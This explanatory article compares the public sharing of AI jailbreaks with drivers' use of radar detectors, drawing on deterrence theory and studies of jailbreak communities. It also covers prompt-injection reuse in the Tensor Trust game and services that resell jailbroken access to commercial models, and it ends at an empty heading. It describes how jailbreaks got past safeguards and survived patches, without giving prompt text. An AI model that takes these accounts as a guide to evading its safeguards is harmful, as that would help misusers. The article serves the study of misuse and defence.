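# Online sharing of AI jailbreaks compared with drivers' evasion of traffic enforcement

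## How shared evasion weakens enforcement

Shared evasion occurs when one person finds a way round a rule, or round the people who enforce it, and passes it on to many others. Drivers do this when they warn each other of police checkpoints or recommend radar detectors. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models try to stop them from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon or a computer attack, and people who get past those restrictions often post their method online for others to copy. In both settings, one person's discovery lets others get away with more, which weakens some kinds of enforcement much more than others.

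### Jailbreaks and safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its safeguards should have stopped. Safeguards are everything a developer uses to prevent misuse. Some jailbreaks work only for one narrow task, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, sets the threshold at three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain and compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, a trivial procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards.

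Developers increasingly combine several safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Clymer and colleagues describe a full set for a hypothetical company, choosing layers that they expect leading developers to use:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
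- Classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, check each request and each answer and block those they judge harmful.
- Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account.
- Account action starts with a temporary suspension for repeated suspicious requests, moves on to a ban, and in the worst cases ends with a report to the authorities.
- A bounty pays people who report jailbreaks to the developer.
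- Patching adds known jailbreaks to the training data of the model and the classifiers, in this hypothetical case every 24 hours.

### Deterrence and the chance of detection

Traffic police rely mainly on deterrence, which means discouraging offences by making people expect to be caught and penalised. Theorists since Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century have divided this threat into three parts. Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to a penalty, severity is how much the penalty hurts, and speed is how soon the penalty follows the offence.

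The economist Gary Becker gave the theory its modern form in 1968. As Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, summarises it, a would-be offender weighs the gain from the act against the chance of detection and the penalty that detection brings. In symbols, a person offends when

B > p × F

where B is the benefit, p the chance of detection and F the penalty.

A hypothetical driver gains 50 from an illegal trip and faces a penalty of 1,000 if caught. If the police catch one such trip in ten, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100, twice the benefit, so the driver stays at home. If other drivers then start sharing warnings and the chance of detection falls to 3%, the expected penalty drops to 30 and the driver makes the trip, even though the law, the fine and the number of officers on the road have not changed. The driver expects to gain from the trip whenever the chance of detection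 is below 5%.

The arithmetic treats certainty and severity as interchangeable, since halving one and doubling the other leaves the product unchanged. Offenders do not seem to respond that way. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research on crime, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of punishment. Penalties in Florida rise sharply at 18, when offenders pass to the adult courts, yet a careful study of individual crime histories there found no detectable drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, but it took an enormous penalty: people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people with one. By contrast, in a randomised trial with people who had not paid their court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive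 to pay. There is much less evidence on the speed of punishment, partly because researchers find it hard to measure.

Research on drivers suggests the same, though the evidence is weaker. Corbett, Simon and O'Connell (1998), in *The deterrence of high speed driving*, asked fast drivers in Britain how often they would exceed 40 mph in a 30 mph area under various combinations of risk and penalty. The typical penalties of the time made only a marginal difference unless drivers could expect one within the next month. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents already drove faster than average, so the result applies more to hardened speeders than to ordinary motorists. Still, if the certainty of a penalty is what mainly deters drivers, warnings are an efficient way to weaken enforcement, because they reduce that certainty.

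People also form their beliefs about p largely from experience. Criminologists used to separate the effect of punishment on the public from its effect on the person punished. In *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, Stafford and Warr (1993) argued for a single theory that covers a person's own punishments, other people's punishments, and cases where either the person or others escaped punishment, which they called punishment avoidance. A driver who has driven home drunk twenty times without meeting a police officer has learned something about the odds of being caught, and so has a friend who hears about it.

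If the theory is right, a posted warning or jailbreak can weaken enforcement in two ways. It lowers the chance of detection for people who use it. It is also evidence that somebody evaded enforcement, which may make readers less afraid even if they never use the method. The size of this effect on belief is uncertain because few studies have tested the theory, and they only partly support it.

### What sharing does to the cost of evasion

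To evade enforcement, somebody has to scout the road, buy a detector or spend evenings trying prompts. If C is the time and money spent finding a method and N people use it, each user's share is about C/N, plus the small trouble of looking it up.

Sharing the cost of evasion can decide whether deterrence survives. Sanchirico counts spending on avoidance as part of the price of the offence, so an offender faces the lowest attainable sum of avoidance costs and expected penalty. Suppose that the hypothetical driver could reduce the chance of detection to 3% only by spending 40 on scouting. Alone, the driver would face a total of 70 (40 for scouting plus an expected penalty of 30) for a trip worth 50, and would stay at home. Three drivers who split the scouting pay about 13 each, or 43 with the expected penalty, so all three set out even though the scouting is no more effective than before.

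Researchers have begun to estimate C, the cost of finding an exploit, for jailbreaks. In July 2026 FAR.AI reported testing four leading models with several hundred thousand automated prompts, and calculated from the results what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. For the weakest model, Grok 4.5, an attack that worked across every domain tested cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. That is over a hundred times the cost for Grok 4.5, but if a thousand users shared the jailbreak, $14,000 would come to only $14 per user.

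The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects a model only while few people use it, so the developer has to fix the flaw before the jailbreak spreads widely.

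The average C/N also does not show how unevenly the effort is divided. The finder does all the work that C measures, and the thousandth reader does almost none, so people who would never have searched for a jailbreak can use one. Clymer and colleagues include this in their account of risk after a model's release, in which the people who find and share jailbreaks may have no harmful purpose but leave their methods available to people who do.

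### Why a higher penalty may not help

With the chance of detection down to 3%, any penalty above 1,667 would again deter the hypothetical driver. Becker's theory supports raising penalties in this way. Patrols are expensive, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state, so the cheapest policy is to catch few people and fine them heavily.

*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can pay to lower their chance of detection. Malik's examples include radar detectors. In Sanchirico's example, cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender facing a $100,000 fine, and $2,000 if the fine is doubled. A heavier penalty therefore discourages the offence but encourages those who still commit it to spend more on concealment.

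Heavier fines may still deter, even if they lead offenders to put more effort into avoidance. Sanchirico argues that for a rational offender who has already chosen the best amount of avoidance, a slightly higher fine adds as much deterrence as it would if avoidance stayed fixed, and that the harm lies in the wasted effort. But this reasoning applies to people who rely on their own avoidance. When drivers pool their sightings, a higher fine gives everyone more reason to report, and each driver's risk falls through the efforts of others. A higher fine could then lose some of its force, or conceivably all of it. This is an extension of the theory rather than a finding. Sanchirico's own cases come mostly from corporate fraud, where people shred documents and lie to investigators, and would be foolish to share their methods with strangers.

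A penalty for evasion gives people a reason to hide the evasion, and a penalty for hiding it creates the same problem again, with no natural end. Sanchirico would keep such penalties but rely more on making evasion less productive, so that each extra hour or dollar spent on it reduces the chance of detection by less. For instance, shredding a file is less effective when employees have a motive to keep secret copies that they can later trade for leniency from prosecutors. On the road, a warning about a checkpoint is less effective if the checkpoint has moved by the time anyone reads it. Only making evasion harder may not be enough, since determined offenders can respond with more effort.

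### Blocking

Blocking prevents an act by making the attempt fail, whether or not anyone is punished. Corbett and colleagues make much the same distinction for speeding, separating physical obstruction from punishment and the threat of it. A chicane slows even a driver who doesn't fear fines. Most traffic enforcement deters drivers through the threat of punishment, whereas most AI safeguards block. When a model refuses or a classifier stops an answer, the user has usually lost a little time and can try again. Bans and reports to the police add some deterrence.

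A block's effectiveness depends on how much effort it takes to get through, compared with how much effort the person is willing to make. Clymer and colleagues use this comparison to model risk, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a harmful project needs answers to 100 questions, and the user can make use of five a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, it takes 80, far too long for someone willing to work on it for only a month. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak, the 60 days shrink to perhaps one, and the project fits within the month again.

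A block can therefore fail more abruptly than a deterrent. The driver who has read the warnings still runs a 3% risk of a large penalty on every trip, but a working universal jailbreak removes most of the barrier at once. However, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can repair the safeguards for every user or withdraw access. It can do neither with an open-weight model, whose files people can download, run and alter themselves.

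How quickly a developer must respond to a jailbreak depends on the harm it enables. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that risk took three months to cross their danger threshold, because the harmful projects they considered take weeks or months of work. In the simulation, a developer that responded within one month would have acted in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they do not extend it to harms that require only a few answers from an AI.

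### What it means for a design to hold up

Counts of fines, bans or patched jailbreaks are poor measures of success, since they can rise because enforcement has improved or because evasion has spread. A better test, for both roads and AI models, is whether the harmful act stays less common after people share ways to evade enforcement. This comparison should include harmful acts that moved elsewhere, and the rate of false positives should be tolerable.

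The harmful act is the drunken journey or the attack that a model helped to plan, not the warning or the jailbreak. Data on these harms is better for roads, because governments count crashes and deaths. The AI evidence is more often indirect. For example, FAR.AI's dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with a particular set of tools, not how many people go on to misuse the model.

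Displacement is the movement of an unwanted act to another place, time, forum or product after enforcement tightens. It can make local figures badly misleading, as an American dispute over speed limits shows. In 1987, 40 states raised the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and several studies attributed a 19 to 30% rise in accidents on those roads to faster traffic. Corbett and colleagues report that Lave and Elias, who looked at fatality rates across whole states, found a decline of 3.4 to 5.1%. Police may have moved to roads where they could save more lives, and some drivers may have switched to the safer interstates. Those states loosened a rule, but the effects of tightening one also need to be measured beyond the place where it applies. FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one AI model to try several others, so misuse of one product may fall without any fall in misuse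 overall.

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, or a lawful driver whom the police stop or flag. False positives are a nuisance, and they also weaken deterrence, because people are deterred by the extra risk that offending brings. Sanchirico notes that the p in the inequality should therefore be the chance of a penalty for the guilty minus the chance of one for the innocent. If the police in the invented example caught 10% of illegal trips but also wrongly fined 6% of lawful ones, breaking the law would add only four percentage points of risk, or an expected penalty of 40, and the driver with 50 to gain would make the trip. When a safeguard wrongly blocks requests, the harm falls on harmless users. A classifier that blocked every question about biology would prevent much misuse but still fail the test, because students and doctors would also lose the model's help.

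## Jailbreak sharing on Reddit, Discord and prompt sites

People started posting jailbreaks as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They used Twitter, Reddit and the chat service Discord, and later websites where users swap prompts, the written instructions given to a model. Most earlier kinds of hacking required technical knowledge, but a jailbreak is usually ordinary text, so anyone who can copy and paste can use one.

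### A year of public sharing

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of this early period. It covers 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, collected from 14 sources that include three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three prompt-sharing websites. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of those posted only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for over 100 days, posting an average of nine each. The busiest account shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and its targets shifted from GPT-3.5, the model that then ran ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

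Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 families of near-identical texts, which they call "communities". Nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and on average two accounts shared each of these over 42 days before it disappeared. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread a jailbreak once they find that it works. That can only be part of the explanation, because in their tests the prompts from small families succeeded almost as often on average as those from large ones (64% of the time, against 69%).

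Reddit and Discord carried at least 62% of the jailbreaks in every month until August 2023, but from September prompt-collection websites carried more than 75%. FlowGPT, the largest of these websites, supplied 405 jailbreaks in all, compared with 225 from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a jailbreak forum that Reddit later closed. Over the whole year, jailbreak families tended to start on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. That pattern weakened after September, and the two newest of the large families appeared only on FlowGPT.

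### How long the jailbreaks worked

To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and checked their relevance by hand. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large families and put every question to six models five times with each prompt. With five of the prompts, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered more than 95% of the time. The earliest of those five had been online for over 240 days.

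The averages can mislead because the forbidden categories included legal opinions and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the share it answered rose from 5% without a jailbreak to 52% with an average one and 100% with the best. An answer counted only if it gave what the question asked for, such as specific steps, rather than a general description of the subject.

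Shen and colleagues then repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5 to see what OpenAI had done about the problem. The table gives the share of forbidden questions each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The jailbreaks' success rates changed very little between the March and June versions of the model, but most of the jailbreaks stopped working in the November version. That version refused even to add one and one when the request was inside a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The refusal suggests that the safeguard reacted to the jailbreak's wording rather than to any danger in the question. Such a safeguard is fast and needs little computation,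 but attackers could typically get past this one in fewer than ten tries. Small alterations raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Three prompts from the small families still worked more than 80% of the time unaltered.

OpenAI therefore made its repair sometime between June and November, after people had been copying the most popular jailbreaks for months. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, responding within one month was soon enough, but that simulation concerned models that could do much more harm than those of 2023.

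Later studies suggest that casual jailbreaking has become harder. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, a 2025 study of real chatbot conversations, found that jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Users kept trying at about the same rate, but newer models produced fewer toxic replies. This is evidence that amateurs are not keeping pace with developers. However, toxicity is an imperfect measure, since a model can give dangerous instructions in polite language.

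*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by contrast, examined 28 jailbreaks, most of them built by experienced testers at government institutes in Britain and the United States or in Anthropic's bounty programme. It found that a model can still work well after giving way to one of them. All 28 are templates that others can apply mechanically to new questions. This fits the cost estimates from FAR.AI and AISI, in which jailbreaks for the strongest models have become expensive to find but remain cheap to pass on.

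### Finders, testers, repairers and packagers

A small group of people keeps jailbreaks in circulation. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in online discussions and adding others they recommended. The interviewees included security researchers, students, an artist and a cannabis farm's stock manager. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. One interviewee thought that perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were really active, trading ideas in group chats and building on each other's finds. Some people who find jailbreaks have since become known by a lasting alias, such as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

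Readers do most of the testing. Shen and colleagues found that comments under jailbreak posts were often about whether the prompt worked, and one website, JailbreakChat, let users vote on it. This feedback saves later readers time, because a long list of jailbreaks is of little use if most no longer work and nobody has marked which.

Inie and colleagues call jailbreak prompts fragile, because one that works today may fail after the developer next updates the model. The 28 long-running accounts did much of the visible reworking of prompts in 2023. The average length of new jailbreaks peaked that year in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated models. This timing is consistent with people repairing old prompts, but doesn't prove it. Repair may be the weakest part of the system, since it depended on far fewer people than posting did.

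Packaging lets people use a jailbreak even if they have no interest in how it works. One interviewee had written a blog post that collected and explained other people's examples, and a reader complained that it was turning jailbreaks into a new craze. Shen and colleagues report that by late 2023, users of sites such as FlowGPT were bundling a jailbreak with a model and publishing the pair as a service, so visitors only had to type a question. They also report that the older forums increasingly served to promote these services.

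### Why people jailbreak models

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed jailbroke models out of curiosity or for fun. One described spending an hour or two in a kind of trance of trial and error. Others enjoyed the attention, and one had reached 100,000 people with a single post. All of them said they meant no harm, but people who jailbreak models for criminal purposes would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview, as the researchers acknowledge.

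Ordinary users give similar reasons. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About 28% had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, which was roughly two thirds of those who had ever met a refusal. This is a much broader definition of jailbreaking than most researchers use, since it includes anyone who simply tried again. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting specific information were about equally common motives. Some people thought the chatbot had refused them by mistake. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

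Research and concern about safety are motives that overlap with curiosity. Some interviewees worked in professional red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. One hoped the hobby would lead to a job. Several wanted to show that developers had less control over their models than they claimed.

That last motive is close to protest. People also jailbreak suspected propaganda bots on social media, which *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) argues is a kind of civil resistance, because a bot that gives itself away can no longer pass as an angry citizen. The paper's example is a widely shared screenshot that nobody has verified, so the paper doesn't show how common or effective the practice is.

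Sexual content is clearly a motive too, although neither the interviews nor the survey measured it. One of the large families of prompts in the Shen collection first appeared in August 2023 and had "explicit" among its most characteristic words. When the researchers used one of the collected jailbreaks to request campaign emails, the model refused on the ground that its sole purpose was to satisfy men's desires.

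The best evidence on crime comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which draws on a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners got more use from ready-made attack scripts than from chatbots, and they valued the company of other hackers as much as the instruction. Hughes and colleagues therefore think the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack is overstated. They also found signs that safeguards were holding back some new forms of harm.

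Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about safeguards. The malicious users it describes rarely needed sophisticated techniques to get a model to cooperate, and one who was refused switched to an uncensored model. The two findings may be compatible, because Cisco Talos looked at people who were already using AI for attacks, and that sample probably leaves out anyone deterred by a refusal.

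### Victims who copy attacks

People can also learn an attack when it is used on them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied this with records from Tensor Trust, an online game about prompt injection, which is text that leads a model to disregard its instructions. Each player guarded a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to break into other accounts by submitting text. Players could read every attack on their own account in full, along with the model's reply and the money lost. The designers provided this history to help players repair their defences, and expected that some would also reuse the attacks.

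The records cover 563,349 attacks between June 2023 and February 2024. Active players both receive and send more attacks, which would distort a simple count of reuse, so Chen and colleagues compared each attack a player received with up to five others that had gone to similar players in the previous 24 hours but never reached that player. Within a week of being beaten by an attack, players had used it against somebody else in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.03% for the matched attacks they had not received. Most of the copying happened within the first day.

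Players were selective about what they copied. They reused failed attacks only 0.7% of the time. They reused near misses, in which the model seemed to grant access but the game scored a failure, only slightly more often, at 1.0%. Attacks that players had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of the successful break-ins, partly because other players had already tested them.

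The same history also helped players defend themselves. Many accounts had been largely abandoned, but of the owners who returned within a week of a break-in, 78% changed their defence and 45% used the attack on others. After a player changed their defence, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against other players over the same period. The change protected only that player's account, so the copied attack could still be used against all the others.

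Reading about attacks rarely turned peaceful players into attackers. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six began with a text they had received. Copying was concentrated among players who were already attacking heavily. A successful attack changed which method players used but had almost no effect on whether they attacked at all. This bears on Stafford and Warr's theory that learning that others have escaped punishment makes people more willing to offend.

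The game differed from real misuse in that its rules allowed and rewarded attacks and the money was virtual. The models also date from 2023. Chen and colleagues could see that an attack had reached an account but not whether the owner had opened the entry, and they did not assign attacks at random. Their suggestion is still worth testing. A security tool could describe an attack well enough for the victim to repair the weakness, but withhold the full text at least until the repair is done.

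### Paid access

Some people charge for jailbreaks that others post for free. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown described Kriminal, a chatbot on the open web whose operators promise criminals an AI that answers everything. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that the operators had no model of their own. They rented access to commercial models, added a jailbreak to every request and sold the answers. Subscriptions cost $12.99 to $99 a month, and there was also a limited free version.

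The evidence that Kriminal relied on Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is fairly good. The site's code listed Grok as the main model for all chats, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when ThreatDown asked what it was. It gave its version as Grok 4, although the code referred to versions of Grok 3. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, but Todd points out in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that nothing else confirmed its use and that it is unclear how the operators would have obtained access.

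Kriminal's size is much less certain, because nobody has verified its operators' claim of more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Those figures would amount to only about eight messages per user. But a business like this may not need many customers. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58. If Kriminal's operators spent about the same, five of the cheapest monthly subscriptions would have covered it, not counting the cost of running the service.

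ThreatDown argues that such a service is hard to shut down because its hosting, payments, search and AI all come from different legitimate companies, each of which sees only its own part. xAI could presumably disrupt the service most by closing the accounts that supply most of the answers, at least until the operators opened new ones. Its terms forbid jailbreaking and reselling output, but according to SiliconANGLE, neither xAI nor Anthropic had said whether it had acted against the accounts.

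Another case from 2026 shows how a free jailbreak can become a product. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks, follows a user called Trim on a Russian-language crime forum. In March, Trim posted a free guide to making Claude Opus write malicious software, and explained that this was a way for a newcomer to earn trust. Another member confirmed in technical detail that the methods worked. In June, Trim returned with an automated tool that used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for weaknesses in websites, offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners to help make money from it. Maor relies largely on Trim's own posts and gives no figures for paying customers or successful attacks.

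Neither case is entirely new. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* covered an earlier Cato Networks investigation with similar findings. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study that traced 212 services of this kind to only eight underlying systems. Other sellers offer access without a jailbreak. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes brokers who offer keys and shared accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

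Claremont Graduate University (2025) warned that many supposed criminal AI platforms were scams or resellers of jailbreaks that seldom worked because OpenAI and other developers kept patching them. Most reports of a booming market come from companies that sell protection against it, and Hughes and colleagues caution that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. The 2026 cases are good evidence that people sell jailbroken access to leading models, but they provide little evidence of how much crime results.

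### Sharing out of public view

Much of the sharing is missing from the public record, and the missing part probably differs from the rest. One large family in the Shen collection circulated on Discord for 109 days before it reached the prompt websites and 142 days before it reached Reddit. The people who posted it had explicitly asked others to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues could see this only because they had joined the server. They found their six servers through a public directory, so their collection excludes groups that stayed out of it.

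Inie and colleagues heard about private group chats and an invitation-only Slack workspace for professional red teamers. Jailbreaks that people report to developers for a reward may never become public. Hughes and colleagues had access to far more underground material than most researchers, but they set out to study the ordinary cybercrime scene, not organised crime groups or governments, which have more money and better reasons to keep quiet.

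Even public posts show only how many people shared a jailbreak, not how many used it. The number of users is the N in the earlier calculation of each user's share of the cost, and for most jailbreaks nobody outside the AI developer can estimate it.

Secrecy may also help a jailbreak last longer, because developers can read public posts and patch the jailbreaks in them, but a private jailbreak reaches fewer people. Of the three jailbreaks that still worked more than 80% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, two came from Discord. Three cases are too few to prove the point, but if private jailbreaks generally do last longer, studies of public posts underestimate how long jailbreaks last.

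## Radar detectors and police radar

A radar detector is a radio receiver mounted in a car to warn the driver of police radar. Like the ready-made jailbreak services on FlowGPT, it lets people use a method of evasion without understanding how it works. Drivers without one can benefit too. Truck drivers tell each other over Citizens Band (CB) radio when a detector has picked up radar, according to the Maryland State Highway Administration's *Use of Drone Radar in Work Zones* (2005), and other drivers may slow down when they see the car ahead brake.

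### Why a detector can pick up radar

Police radar measures speed by sending out a radio wave and comparing it with the echo. The echo from a moving car has a slightly different frequency, and the difference is proportional to the car's speed. At 24.15 GHz, one of the two main frequencies of American police radar in the 1980s, the difference is about 72 cycles per second for each mile per hour. Police must send out a wave to use radar, and a receiver can pick up that wave.

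The detector also has the advantage of distance. The wave weakens as it spreads, so its strength at the car falls with the square of the distance d. The echo then has to spread out again on the way back:

signal at the detector ∝ 1/d²

echo at the radar ∝ 1/d⁴

When the distance between a car and a police radar doubles, the signal reaching the car's detector falls to a quarter of its strength, while the echo returning to the radar falls to a sixteenth. A detector can therefore sound before the car is close enough for police to get a usable reading. Radar beams are also wide enough to reach cars other than the one the officer is measuring.

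### Countermeasures and bans

The simplest police response to detectors is to leave the radar off until a car is close enough to measure. This "instant-on" radar gives the targeted driver almost no warning, although detectors in cars further back may pick up the burst. Pezoldt and Brackett (1988), in *The Impact of Radar Detectors on Highway Traffic Safety*, imitated it by suddenly switching on a transmitter in traffic. Few drivers braked, though at least one braked so hard that observers could see the vehicle's weight shift. More seemed to ease off the accelerator.

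Laser devices measure speed with a beam of light so narrow that little of it reaches other cars. *The Effectiveness of Laser and Radar Based Enforcement Programs* (Jones and Lacey, 1997) reports tests of laser detectors with a sheriff's department in Charleston County, South Carolina. The detectors responded when an officer aimed at the car, but the officer had measured its speed before the driver could react. In separate research in Charleston, 26% of drivers ticketed by police using lasers had radar detectors.

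Police can also search for the detectors. Most detectors of the 1980s were superheterodyne receivers, which generate a weak radio signal and leak some of it, so they could be detected by their emissions, just as police radar can. *A Methodology for Assessing the Impact of Radar Transmissions*, by Simas de Oliveira, Geisheimer and colleagues, describes an experiment in a road work zone designed to identify which passing vehicles carried detectors and study how their drivers responded to radar.

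Some legislatures banned radar detectors altogether. Pezoldt and Brackett (1987), in *The Influence of Radar Detectors on Texas Highway Traffic Speeds*, listed bans in Connecticut, Virginia, the District of Columbia and six Canadian provinces. Courts generally upheld laws written specifically for detectors but rejected attempts to apply older laws against police-radio scanners to detectors. A detector ban targets an object that police can look for, whereas a ban on warning other drivers restricts what people may tell each other.

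The bans do not seem to have worked well. An insurance industry study compared Virginia with Maryland, where detectors were legal, and found that the same proportion of speeding vehicles in both states reacted to radar as if they had a detector, though radar affected overall speeds somewhat less in Virginia. Police officials told Pezoldt and Brackett that bans reduced the use of detectors in cars but had little or no effect on commercial truckers, and that small states could do little while neighbouring states sold the devices. Ten years later, Virginia's state police unofficially estimated that 15 to 25% of vehicles on one interstate used detectors. Nobody had useful figures on speeds before and after a ban, so the effect of bans on speeding is unknown.

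Drivers also had a financial reason to break the ban. An undated page by enthusiasts, *Radar Detectors*, puts the price of a detector at about $150, well below the insurance surcharges that can follow a speeding ticket for three years. When the page was written, only Virginia and the District of Columbia banned detectors in the United States, so Connecticut had evidently dropped its ban. According to DriveSmartBC's *Are Radar Detectors Legal in BC?*, British Columbia still allows detectors in cars and commercial trucks.

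### How long warned drivers stay slow

In March 1987, Pezoldt and Brackett sent two unmarked cars, about five miles apart, along more than 1,000 miles of Texas highway to measure how detectors affected traffic. The speed limit was 55 mph on every road. Both cars measured the speed of oncoming traffic with radar that commercial detectors could not pick up, and the second car also transmitted ordinary police radar. Any difference between the two sets of speeds should therefore come mainly from detectors, including their indirect effects through CB messages and other drivers' braking.

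| | No detectable radar | Detectable radar |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, average speed | 60.3 mph | 58.5 mph |
| Trucks at 66 to 70 mph | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Trucks above 70 mph | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Cars, average speed | 60.6 mph | 60.6 mph |
| Cars above 70 mph | 4.3% | 2.8% |

The average car did not slow down, but far fewer trucks and somewhat fewer cars travelled at the highest speeds. The 1988 study used the same method on more than 30,000 vehicles in Ohio, New York, Texas and New Mexico, with less consistent results. Where detectable radar made a difference, the share of vehicles more than 5 mph over the limit was typically 1.5 to 5 times higher without the radar. On many roads the radar made no difference, and on rural interstates in Ohio 40% of cars exceeded 65 mph with it on, compared with 36% without it.

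Unlike these studies, Teed, Lund and Knoblauch's *The duration of speed reductions attributable to radar detectors* (dated to 1991 by Jones and Lacey) followed drivers down the road after the warning. When the researchers exposed the whole traffic stream to police radar, the share of vehicles more than 10 mph over the limit fell from 42% to 28%. One mile later it was back up to 38%. About 45% of the speeding vehicles carried detectors. Those vehicles slowed by about 15% when radar reached them and regained nearly half of the lost speed within the mile.

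Defenders of detectors say that warned drivers slow down, including drivers whom no officer would have stopped. When the US road safety agency invited comments on the 1988 study, one member of the public wrote that detectors slow many drivers and remind them of the law. The figures support the claim that drivers slow down, but the effect is brief. Fast driving fell by 14 percentage points, but 10 of those points had returned after a mile, so most of the speeding was displaced a short distance along the road.

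The one-mile result does not show that detectors make people drive faster. The same drivers might speed without detectors and get more tickets, a possibility Pezoldt and Brackett left open in both studies. They still judged the influence of detectors to be negative. Police campaigns try to make drivers believe that enforcement is more common than budgets allow, and a detector reduces drivers' uncertainty on the many roads without enforcement.

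### Detector owners and crashes

In *Are Radar Detector Users Less Safe Than Non Users*, Cooper and Pinili (1992) compared 174 drivers who had bought special insurance for equipment that included a radar detector against a random sample of similar size, stratified by social and demographic characteristics. The detector owners had significantly more accident claims and speeding convictions from 1986 to 1989.

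This comparison cannot show that detectors cause crashes, because people who like to drive fast have more reason to buy one. Drivers of the same age and background can still differ in how fast they like to drive and how many miles they drive. Some of the crashes may also have happened before the driver had a detector, because the owners bought the insurance in 1988 and 1989 but the comparison counts claims from 1986.

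A 1987 telephone survey by the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White/Clancy Shulman, however, found that detector users drove farther between accidents than other drivers, averaging about 234,000 miles against 175,000. They reported more accidents in the previous year, but they also drove more. According to the 1988 study, Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety objected that the two groups differed in age, sex, social background and annual mileage. Lund also pointed out that the survey did not address whether the users would have crashed more or less often without detectors. Researchers could test this by giving detectors to a random half of a group of new users and comparing crashes later, but Pezoldt and Brackett thought such an experiment would be expensive and ethically difficult.

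### Decoy transmitters

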